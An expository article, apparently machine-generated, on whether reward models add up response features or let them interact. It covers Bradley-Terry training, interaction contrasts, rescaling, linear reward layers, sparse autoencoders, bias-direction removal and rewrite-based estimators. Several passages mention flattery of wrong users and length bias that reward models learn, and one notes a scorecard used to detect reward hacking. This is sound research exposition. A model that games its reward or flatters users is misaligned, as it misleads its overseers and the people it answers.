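# Do reward models score response features additively or through interactions?

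## What it means for a reward model to add up features

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. Some researchers call it a preference model. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Developers train the reward model on many of these judgements, and it can then score any response, including ones no person has read. They use the scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the best of several responses.

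Named features are properties of a response that a person can describe and label, such as length, formatting, hedging ("I may be wrong, but...") and correctness. In the simplest account, a reward model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, such as some points for correctness, a few for length and a small deduction for hedging. Features might instead interact, so that hedging lowers a correct answer's score but raises a wrong one's. If the score is a sum, a developer can measure an unwanted length bonus once and subtract it everywhere, but if length interacts with other features, a bonus measured on one kind of response may be the wrong correction for another.

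### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data consist of prompts, each with a response that a rater chose and a response that the rater rejected. The raters may be people or other language models. To connect these choices to scores, developers mostly use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ to

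P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.8 gives a 69% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

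A developer usually builds a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a pretrained language model, as in the code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The layer takes the network's internal state at the end of the response and returns one number, the score. The training loss is 0.37 when the chosen response scores 0.8 above the rejected one, and 1.17 when it scores 0.8 below.

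The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change any probability. Comparisons therefore identify only reward differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The undetermined constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 2.0 on one prompt and 1.0 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

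The loss does not require the score to be a sum over named features, though some early statistical versions built that sum in. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall in 1973 assumed that a competitor's ability was a linear combination of features, and De Soete and Winsberg in 1993 used splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. Liu and colleagues show that with a linear score, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Springall's model was additive by assumption, whereas a modern reward model may or may not become additive through training. Its last layer does add up internal features, meaning directions in the network's activations, but those need not match anything a person would name.

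### Selecting and training with the score

Best-of-N selection is the simpler use. A language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score, no matter how large its lead is. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) and *BOND* (2024) both train a language model to imitate best-of-N without the repeated sampling, and both point out that their objectives stay the same under any transformation of the scores that preserves their order.

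RLHF changes the language model itself. It samples responses, scores them, and updates the model (in this role called the policy) to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximises is

average score − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

The reference policy is the language model before RLHF. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from the reference, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that drift. Here the size of score differences does matter, because the objective weighs score against drift. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies.

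Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a sharper version in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the responses that a policy is likely to produce. The time RLHF needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore make training arbitrarily slow if its scores for likely responses are close enough together. The proof assumes exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. For best-of-N, by contrast, a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal.

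### Additive scoring and the interaction contrast

Scoring is additive when the score has the form

r(x, y) = b(x) + f₁ + f₂ + ...

Here b(x) depends only on the prompt, f₁ depends only on the first feature of the response, f₂ only on the second, and so on. A given change to one feature therefore changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are. Features interact when the size of that change depends on the other features.

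For two yes-or-no features, A and B, a single number measures the departure. It needs four scores:

interaction contrast = r(both) − r(A only) − r(B only) + r(neither).

Under additive scoring the contrast is zero, because every term is added as many times as it is subtracted. Experimental psychologists use the same arithmetic on reaction times. *The power of one*, a study of memory and distraction, weighted the averages of four conditions by −1, 1, 1 and −1 and summed them to test whether one factor's effect depended on another.

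Suppose a reward model gives the following scores to four answers to one factual question. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The wrong, plain answer scores 0.5. Making it correct adds 1.5, for a score of 2.0, and hedging it instead adds 0.4, for a score of 0.9. If the score were a sum, doing both would give 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 2.4. The correct, hedged answer scores only 1.2, so the contrast is 1.2 − 2.0 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −1.2.

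That −1.2 has two equally good readings. Hedging lowers a correct answer's score by 0.8 and raises a wrong answer's score by 0.4, a difference of 1.2. Correctness adds 1.5 points to a plain answer but only 0.3 to a hedged one, also a difference of 1.2. The contrast is symmetric in the two features, so it gives no grounds for calling one the cause and the other the modifier. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the hedged version would beat the plain version in 31% of comparisons between correct answers and 60% of comparisons between wrong ones.

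This interaction would change the outcome of both best-of-N and RLHF. Best-of-N over these four answers returns the correct, plain one, whereas with an additive model that has the same single-feature effects it would return the correct, hedged one. In RLHF, a policy that is right half the time would have a score variance of 0.56 on this question if it never hedged, but only 0.02, about 25 times smaller, if it always hedged. Razin and colleagues' result implies that a policy that starts out hedging everything could learn very slowly from such a reward model to be correct, even though the model scores correct answers above wrong ones in both columns. Whether a reward model should rank hedged and plain answers this way is a separate question from whether it adds up features.

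Each contrast is measured on one prompt with one set of wordings. Averaging over many prompts can hide interactions. If the contrast is +1.2 on half the prompts and −1.2 on the other half, the average is zero even though the scoring isn't additive on any of them. The number of contrasts also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features make 45 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more.

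### Interaction, curvature and correlation

People use "it depends" for at least four different situations, and the first two below are the ones that break additive scoring.

- Interaction between two features of a response: a hedge lowers the score of a correct answer and raises the score of a wrong one.
- Interaction between a feature and the prompt: bullet points raise the score of a recipe and lower the score of a letter of condolence.
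- Curvature in one feature: going from 100 to 200 words adds 0.6 points and going from 200 to 300 adds 0.3, whatever else the response contains.
- Correlation between features: in the training data, longer responses are more often correct.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026), which studies human and language model evaluators rather than reward models, uses examples from scientific peer review to distinguish interaction from curvature. If a better contribution rating raises the overall score more when the paper is also sound, that is an interaction. If raising the contribution rating from 1 to 2 matters less than raising it from 3 to 4, that is curvature, which a sum can represent by letting f₁ be a curve.

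A curved response to one feature can look like an interaction between other features that both affect it. For example, a reward model might respond only to length, with the bonus in the list above, and give a bare 100-word answer a score of 1.0. Adding either a worked example or a paragraph of caveats, each 100 words long, raises the score to 1.6, and adding both raises it to 1.9. The contrast between "has a worked example" and "has caveats" is 1.9 − 1.6 − 1.6 + 1.0 = −0.3, even though the reward model is exactly additive in its only feature, length. Whether a score is additive always depends on which features are listed. An investigator who leaves length off the list will find interactions among features that make responses longer.

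An interaction is a property of the scoring function, so a correlation across a collection of responses doesn't show whether one exists. Lamparth and colleagues measured a correlation between two features in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum on which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controls for model and prompt. This correlation between flattery and brevity doesn't show how a reward model would score a response that was both flattering and long. Correlations between a feature and the score also leave open whether features interact. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and the scores of three reward models, and raters in all three training datasets had chosen the longer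 response somewhat more often than not. A flat bonus per word could produce those figures, but so could a bonus that only correct answers receive.

If features interact, hedging has no single effect on the score, and its average effect depends on correlation and imbalance in the dataset. In the worked example, suppose hedging is equally common among right and wrong answers. With the same reward model, hedging lowers the score by 0.56 on average if 80% of the answers are correct, but raises it by 0.16 if 20% are. Kitch and Shah prove more generally that when the true preference function is not linear and the sample is unbalanced, a linear regression can reverse the order of importance of two criteria. They also construct preference functions on which additive models, even with interaction terms, do about as badly as guessing. These functions are worst cases, and those of real evaluators may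 be far simpler.

### Why the scale matters

The undetermined constant cancels out of the contrast. All four responses answer the same prompt, so the constant is added twice and subtracted twice. A score difference is the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other, so a contrast of −1.2 means that the odds in favour of the hedged version are 0.3 times as high among correct answers as among wrong ones.

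A nonlinear transformation of the scores can remove an interaction without changing the order of the responses. Suppose a response scores 1 with neither feature, 2 with A alone, 3 with B alone, and 6 with both. The interaction contrast is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. If we take logarithms of the scores, the order stays the same but the contrast becomes log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0.

*Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (Luce and Tukey, 1964) introduced additive conjoint measurement, a theory that uses only the order of the outcomes and gives conditions under which some numerical scale makes the effects add. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* contrasts this with ordinary analysis of variance, which tests for additivity on the data's original scale. With two yes-or-no features, a suitable scale exists if each feature's effect has the same direction whether the other feature is present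 or absent.

No rescaling can remove an interaction in which an effect changes sign. In the worked example, any transformation that preserves order keeps the correct, plain answer above the correct, hedged one and the wrong, hedged answer above the wrong, plain one, so the contrast stays negative on every scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives another example of an interaction that survives all changes of scale, a gene variant that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states that a rescaling can remove an interaction if the lines on its graph do not cross. Whether they cross can depend on which feature is on the horizontal axis. In the worked example, the lines for correct and wrong answers never meet when hedging is on that axis, but the lines for plain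 and hedged answers cross when correctness is.

Logarithms of reward model scores are a poor scale for measuring removable interactions, because the scores' zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 is a change that no comparison data could detect. It leaves the contrast at 2 on the original scale but moves it from 0 to 0.12 on the logarithmic scale. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to the added constant, and they subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt before transforming the scores.

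Studies of human raters and language model judges usually report win rates, which can show an interaction even when the features add up in the underlying score. Suppose two features each add 2 points, with no interaction, to the score of a response that starts level with a fixed opponent. Its win rate is 50% with neither feature, 88% with either one and 98% with both. Adding the two separate gains to 50% would give 126%. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the same problem in experiments on belief, where factors that add on the underlying scale interact when the experimenter plots probabilities. Converting win rates to log-odds before computing a contrast avoids this problem.

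A removable interaction doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, because some additive score gives the same ranking. RLHF, however, depends on the scores themselves, not just their order. Wang and colleagues consider two responses, one that beats the reference response 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten. Training on their transformed scores, which have the same order, multiplies it by 1.01. The transformation also improved the trained policies in their experiments with small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. With the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and again with β = 1, the response with both features gains a factor of about 148 over the response with neither, because the policy that RLHF converges to weights responses exponentially by score. If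 the effects had simply added, the response with both features would have scored 4 and the factor would have been about 20.

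## How the final layer computes the score

The last layer of a standard reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of its inputs. Several research groups have used this to split scores into labelled contributions, and one has used it to remove unwanted contributions. But earlier layers are non-linear and can combine features before the sum. So a score can be an exact sum over internal features even when response features such as hedging and correctness interact.

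### A weighted sum over the last activation

Write h for the network's activation at the last token of the response, a list of 4,096 numbers in a typical 8-billion-parameter model. The reward layer holds a list of weights w of the same length and a constant b. The score is

r = w·h + b,

where w·h means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If h is a sum of parts, h = h₁ + h₂ + ..., the score splits the same way:

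r = w·h₁ + w·h₂ + ... + b.

This works for every way of cutting up h, including meaningless ones.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, splits h into parts according to which component of the network produced them. In a transformer, each attention layer and each multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds its output to a running total, and h is the total after the last layer. Just before the reward layer, the network rescales the total by its overall size, so the split is exact only if that scale is held fixed. Nadaf applied the method to two open reward models, one from Skywork and the other ArmoRM. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 preference pairs, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness.

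Changing one component's output also changes the outputs of later layers, so the total effect on the score differs from that component's contribution to this sum. Nadaf measured the total effect by activation patching, which copies one component's output from the run on the rejected response into the run on the preferred one. If later layers' outputs stayed the same, the score would change by the difference between the component's contributions in the two runs. On one helpfulness pair, patching Skywork's first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points, while the largest contribution in the sum was 5.6. Across the 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

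Those correlations come from one pair per category, and part of the mismatch may be an artefact. Nadaf found almost no patching effect for the late MLPs and suggests that parallel paths compensate for them. But only the rescaling and the reward layer follow the last MLP, and neither can compensate for it. The library copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the copy never reaches the last token of the chosen response, where the reward layer computes the score. The large effects of the early layers are less surprising, since every later layer builds on them.

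### Splitting the score with sparse autoencoders

The output of the thirty-first MLP has no obvious meaning, so researchers have looked for parts that a person could label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + c + e.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is the strength with which that internal feature is active, usually zero. The vector c is constant, and e is the reconstruction error. Multiplying through by w gives

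r = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + ... + w·e + constant.

Each unit of feature i adds w·dᵢ points to the score, and w·e is the part of the score that the features don't account for. Even when the error e is small compared with h, it can still matter if it lies along w.

Nadaf's library includes this decomposition, but the paper lists running it on a reward model as a future experiment. Nadaf acknowledges that some of the variation in scores would stay unexplained but does not say how much.

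Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, built a scorecard of this kind for cases where the original reward model is unavailable. They train a new reward network to pick out a response by the RLHF-trained model from among responses by the model before RLHF, then fit a sparse autoencoder to the new network's last activation. Both the new network and the autoencoder can introduce error. In tests against five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of pairs. To limit the autoencoder's error, its training loss penalises the square of w·e as well as the size of e, but Beigi and colleagues do not report how much of w·e remains. They used the scorecard to detect reward hacking.

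The Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM), which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, has no such error, because its reward layer reads the features directly:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...

Zhang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded the layers above it, froze the encoder, and trained the lower layers and the reward weights on 80,000 preference pairs. The largest version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of them active at once. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork reward model nearly twice its size. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the benchmark score to 68.4. So restricting the reward to a sum over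 sparse features need not reduce accuracy, but anything the encoder misses cannot affect the reward.

This arithmetic applies only to features that the reward layer reads directly. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder three-quarters of the way up a reward model, looked for features whose activity differed between chosen and rejected responses, and found 32 related to safety. Those features still pass through the last quarter of the network before the score is computed, so a given increase in one of them doesn't change the score by a fixed number of points.

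The labels given to features and directions can also be wrong. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on the activations of a language model, not a reward model, and found features that separated high-reward from low-reward reasoning. Those features mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. For example, 99% of the high-reward solutions put the final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts by contrasting pairs of texts, without an autoencoder, and added them to Skywork's activations. The directions labelled "confidence" and "hedging" both raised the score, though the two properties are near opposites.

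### How a sum over internal features can hide an interaction

The invented scores for correct and hedged answers had an interaction contrast of −1.2. Three internal features and a constant b of 0.5 reproduce these scores exactly. The first feature adds 0.3 points and is active when the answer is correct, the second adds 0.4 and is active when it is hedged, and the third adds 1.2 and is active only when it is both correct and plain.

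| Answer | Correct (0.3) | Hedged (0.4) | Correct and plain (1.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Correct, hedged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The final layer computes every score as an exact sum of features with fixed weights, but hedging and correctness still interact. The interaction comes entirely from the third feature, a conjunction of "confident" and "correct". A network can compute this feature with a single rectified unit, a standard component that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. With correct and hedged coded as 0 or 1, the unit's output is max(0, correct − hedged).

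The interaction contrast is itself a sum, so it splits in the same way as the score:

contrast of r = (w·d₁) × contrast of f₁ + (w·d₂) × contrast of f₂ + ... + contrast of w·e.

In the example, the first two features have contrasts of zero and the third has a contrast of −1. The third feature is worth 1.2 points per unit, so the score's contrast is −1.2. The score is additive in the named features if every internal feature is additive in them, or if the internal features' departures from additivity cancel out, but the reward layer doesn't guarantee either condition. In the extreme case, the lower layers could compute the entire score by any rule and store it along one direction, which the reward layer would then read off.

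Labels on real features sometimes describe conjunctions. Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o label features of a reward that favoured length by summarising the text that activated each one most. Five of the features fell under "unnecessary caveats", and whether a caveat is unnecessary depends on the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues may have found another conjunction when they changed the weight of SARM's most safety-related feature. Scores rose for the chosen responses to safety prompts and barely moved for the other responses. A feature that behaves this way responds to a safe answer to a dangerous request, which combines a property of the prompt with a property of the response. The evidence is inconclusive because the other responses included both the rejected responses to safety prompts and the responses to all other prompts, so a shift in the rejected ones could have been hard to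 see.

SARM's encoder also creates interactions. It keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so an edit that activates one feature can also change the score by pushing an unrelated feature below the cutoff.

When Nadaf added increasing amounts of each concept direction to Skywork's activations, the score changed along nearly straight lines. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between the direction and w. A linear reward layer would produce such a constant ratio by itself if the added direction reached it almost unchanged, so the straight lines are little evidence about whether the concepts' effects on the score add up when a writer puts them into a response.

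### Removing a direction from the activation

If a feature corresponds to one direction in h, a developer can try to delete it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models. They collected activations for responses with a feature and for matched responses without it, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length 1. This is a difference-of-means probe. For hedging, the matched pairs were "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." and "The answer is ...", followed by the same answer. With p as the probe's direction, they replaced h with

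h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

The number p·h measures how far the activation extends along p. Setting α to 1 removes that component completely, and 0.5 removes half of it. The change in score follows directly:

r′ − r = w·h′ − w·h = −α(p·h)(w·p).

The correction varies between responses because p·h varies, while w·p is the same for every response. Even two hedged answers, or two plain ones, can get different corrections. The correction would be equivalent to subtracting a constant from every hedged answer only if p·h had the same value for all hedged answers and were zero for all plain ones.

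The change can also be large with almost no effect on accuracy. In one of the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested, removing the hedging direction cut the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy moved by a tenth of a percentage point. The smaller gaps would still change the outcome of RLHF.

The three-feature example shows what the method does to an interaction. Subtracting the plain activations from the hedged ones and averaging over the four answers gives 0 for the first feature, 1 for the second and −0.5 for the third. Scaling this vector to length 1 gives p = (0, 0.89, −0.45), so w·p is −0.18.

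| Answer | p·h | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | −0.45 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| Correct, hedged | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.06 |

The removal eliminated the average penalty for hedging, which had been 0.2 points, but left most of the interaction. Hedging still lowers a correct answer's score by 0.56 and raises a wrong answer's by 0.56, so the interaction contrast has only moved from −1.2 to −1.12.

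With α = 1, the projection removes the entire difference between the two groups' mean activations, so a linear reward layer must give both groups the same mean score, whether or not the feature is additive. The interaction contrast changes by −α(w·p) times the contrast of p·h. If p·h is additive in the named features, its contrast is zero, and removal leaves the interaction unchanged.

### What success and failure show

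The probe is therefore guaranteed to succeed on the texts that defined it, so only success on new texts is informative. Fein and colleagues found such success for both hedging and length. This shows that much of each feature's average effect runs along one direction that new responses share, but not that the effect is the same size in all of them. They built their length probe entirely from correct answers to school mathematics problems, pairing versions that averaged 171 and 477 words. If length had a different effect on wrong answers, this probe would not have captured it.

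Fein and colleagues call a bias "low-complexity" if removal works and "high-complexity" if it doesn't. Length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list are low-complexity, while agreement with the user and a preference for the style of particular language models are high-complexity. They describe this as a practical division, not a claim about whether a bias is strictly linear. As a check that didn't depend on the probes, they trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They scored each classifier by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The ranges below cover the five reward models.

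| Bias | AUC before removal | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with a wrong user or a right one | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The table gives mixed support for Fein and colleagues' two classes, though they read it as supporting them. After one removal, style is closer to chance than length is in most of the models, the opposite of what the classes predict. Before removal, style and position overlap almost completely. Calling style complex therefore requires other evidence, such as its dependence on content.

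A failed removal does not show that features interact, either. A model could store length along several directions that each add points, so removing one would leave the rest. A direction could also carry useful information along with the bias.

Agreement is the most instructive case, because Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or making some other sacrifice. A purely additive reward model with a flat bonus for agreeing would behave the same way, since removing the bonus would remove it in both cases. The developer wants an interaction, where agreeing is rewarded only when the user is right, but failing to get one by deleting a direction is compatible with additive scoring. The near-chance AUCs in the last row are also consistent with additive scoring, though they don't establish it.

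### Building the sum into the model

Instead of looking for a sum inside a finished reward model, a developer can build one in. An influential early design was ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Its developers took an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, froze it, and fitted a linear layer that predicts separate ratings from h. There are 19 of these objectives, among them helpfulness, correctness, honesty and verbosity. A second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and decides how much each objective counts:

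r(x, y) = g₁(x)s₁(x, y) + g₂(x)s₂(x, y) + ... + g₁₉(x)s₁₉(x, y).

The sₖ are the objective scores and the gₖ are the gate's weights, which sum to 1. The calculation also uses a fixed matrix, intended to reduce bias, and remains linear in the objective scores.

For any one prompt the weights are constants, so ArmoRM is additive in its 19 objective scores, but it is not additive across prompts because the weights change. If the gate gives verbosity a weight of 0.3 on a request for a tutorial and 0.1 on a request for a date, raising the verbosity score by one point adds 0.3 to the first response's final score and 0.1 to the second's. The designers built in this interaction between feature and prompt deliberately. As a result, ArmoRM has no single w. Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 objective directions instead, and Nadaf warns that treating any one direction as the true one would be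 misleading.

The sum, however, is over objective scores, not properties of the text. Each sₖ is a linear function of the same h, which is computed by non-linear layers. If the people or models who rated helpfulness gave credit for detail only when the answer was right, the helpfulness score can contain that interaction, and ArmoRM will add it to the total at whatever weight the gate assigns. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, an audit of the 19 outputs, reaches the related conclusion that an output's name does not establish whether anyone can audit it.

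## Measuring an interaction by editing responses

Investigators can test for an interaction without examining the network's internals by editing responses and comparing their scores. The direct test is to write each response in all four combinations of two features, score the four versions, and average the interaction contrast, which is how much one feature's effect changes when the other feature changes, over many prompts. Many published tests edit only one feature at a time, which measures the feature's average effect but not what that effect depends on.

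### Four versions of each response

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The four answers name Canberra or Sydney, with or without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. The contrast is the effect of the hedge on the Canberra answer minus its effect on the Sydney answer. Repeating this on n prompts gives n contrasts. If s is their standard deviation, the average contrast has a standard error of

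s / √n.

The average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. An investigator should report s as well, because contrasts of opposite sign cancel in the average.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and wordings. If each version has only one wording, contrasts that differ between prompts could reflect real differences between the prompts or accidents of phrasing. Writing several hedges for each answer helps distinguish these explanations, because only the phrasing varies within a prompt.

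The edits also have to leave other features unchanged. Fixed phrases like the one above do this fairly well but work for few features, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the response. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call such rewrites approximations and give the example of length changing along with clarity. If the correct version of an answer is also longer, a nonlinear effect of length on the reward can look like an interaction.

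### Why a contrast needs more data

Suppose an investigator scores 400 responses to 400 different prompts, 100 in each of the four combinations, and the scores in each combination have a standard deviation of 2. The average effect of hedging is the mean of 200 hedged responses minus the mean of 200 plain ones, with a standard error of 2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2. The contrast adds and subtracts four means of 100 responses each, so its standard error is 2 × √(4/100) = 0.4. In general, with m responses per combination and a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are

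average effect of one feature: σ / √m

interaction contrast: 2σ / √m.

An effect of 0.8 points would therefore be four standard errors from zero if it belonged to one feature, but only two if it were an interaction contrast. Reducing the contrast's standard error to 0.2 takes 1,600 responses instead of 400. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. If the contrast is half the size of the single-feature effect, it takes sixteen times as many responses to estimate it with the same relative precision. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post, uses this reasoning.

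Using the same prompts for all four versions reduces both standard errors, because anything that raises all four scores equally cancels. If wording contributes a standard deviation of only 0.5 and the prompt contributes the rest, 100 prompts give standard errors of 0.05 for the average effect and 0.10 for the contrast. The standard error of the contrast is still twice as large, and it grows if the true contrast varies between prompts.

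These formulas assume that every combination has the same noise and the same number of responses. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the general version, in which the variance of the contrast is the sum of each combination's variance divided by its number of responses. The smallest group contributes the most to that sum. If only 10 of the 400 responses were both wrong and hedged, and the other three groups had 130 each, the standard error would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. An investigator who edits responses can avoid this by producing the same number for each combination, which is harder with responses collected from a language model.

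Unequal noise can matter just as much. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) tested whether two changes to a language model training recipe interact, with ten runs per combination. The standard deviation was 11 with neither change, 35 and 45 with each change alone, and 112 with both. The contrast's standard error was 1.6 times what the equal-noise formula gave with a pooled standard deviation, and the 95% interval included zero. Calculating s from the contrasts themselves avoids assuming equal noise.

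A common shortcut is to test each group separately and infer an interaction when only one effect is statistically significant. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this shortcut among the reasons that underpowered studies of interactions appear to succeed. Suppose hedging lowers the scores of correct answers by 0.8 and of wrong answers by 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.3. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.42. That difference is no evidence of an interaction.

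Published interaction effects also use different scales. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials that test two treatments at once, defines the interaction as half the difference between a treatment's effects with and without the other treatment. Halving gives the interaction the same standard error as a main effect, but it also halves the estimate, so the test is no more sensitive.

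*PRISM* (2026) shows why the scale matters. It tested all four combinations for 15 pairs of attributes, but on language model judges. Instead of editing the responses, it edited the judges' instructions to give each attribute more or less weight. The typical interaction was 0.30 or 0.34 times the typical main effect, depending on how strongly the instructions were worded. *PRISM* divides both sums of scores by four, so its main effect is half the average effect defined above and its interaction is a quarter of the contrast. On the scale used here, the ratios are about 0.60 and 0.68. The instructions clearly did not combine additively, but this is little evidence of how features of a response combine.

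### Rewriting a response twice

A reward model can also react to changes that the rewriter made by accident. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much one yes-or-no attribute changes a reward model's score, with a correction for these accidental changes.

The simplest estimate, which Reber and colleagues call naive, compares existing responses without rewriting any of them. It is the average score of responses that have the attribute minus the average score of those that don't. If the longer responses in a dataset are also more helpful, the estimate mixes the effects of length and helpfulness.

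The single-rewrite method compares each response with a version in which a language model has switched the attribute and, ideally, nothing else. In practice, the model also corrects other things. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews. Their attribute was whether the review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. The single-rewrite estimate would wrongly attribute the 2-point difference to the vowel.

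RATE rewrites the rewrite, switching the attribute back. The third version of that review started with a vowel again, had no typos, and scored −5.6. Comparing the second version with the third gives an effect of zero, which is correct. For any response, RATE ignores the original's score and computes

score of the rewritten version with the attribute − score of the rewritten version without it,

where one version has been through the rewriter once and the other twice. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero and RATE's stayed close to it. For several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and a smaller effect of sentiment.

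Averaging these differences over different sets of responses gives three quantities:

- The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers responses that originally had the attribute.
- The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers responses that originally lacked it.
- The average treatment effect (ATE) covers all of them, so it is the average of the other two weighted by the size of each group.

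### What RATE assumes about additivity

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. Write W for the attribute, Z for the features that the rewriter never changes, such as topic, and ξ for the features that it may change by accident, such as typos. The first assumption is that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter switches W. The second is that the score has the form

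r = g(x, W, Z) + k(x, ξ).

The two rewritten versions have the same Z, so their scores differ by g(x, 1, Z) − g(x, 0, Z) plus a difference between two values of k. Under the first assumption, those two values have the same average, so their difference averages zero. Under the second, ξ contributes the same amount whether W is present or absent, so the remaining g(x, 1, Z) − g(x, 0, Z) is also the effect of switching W in the original text.

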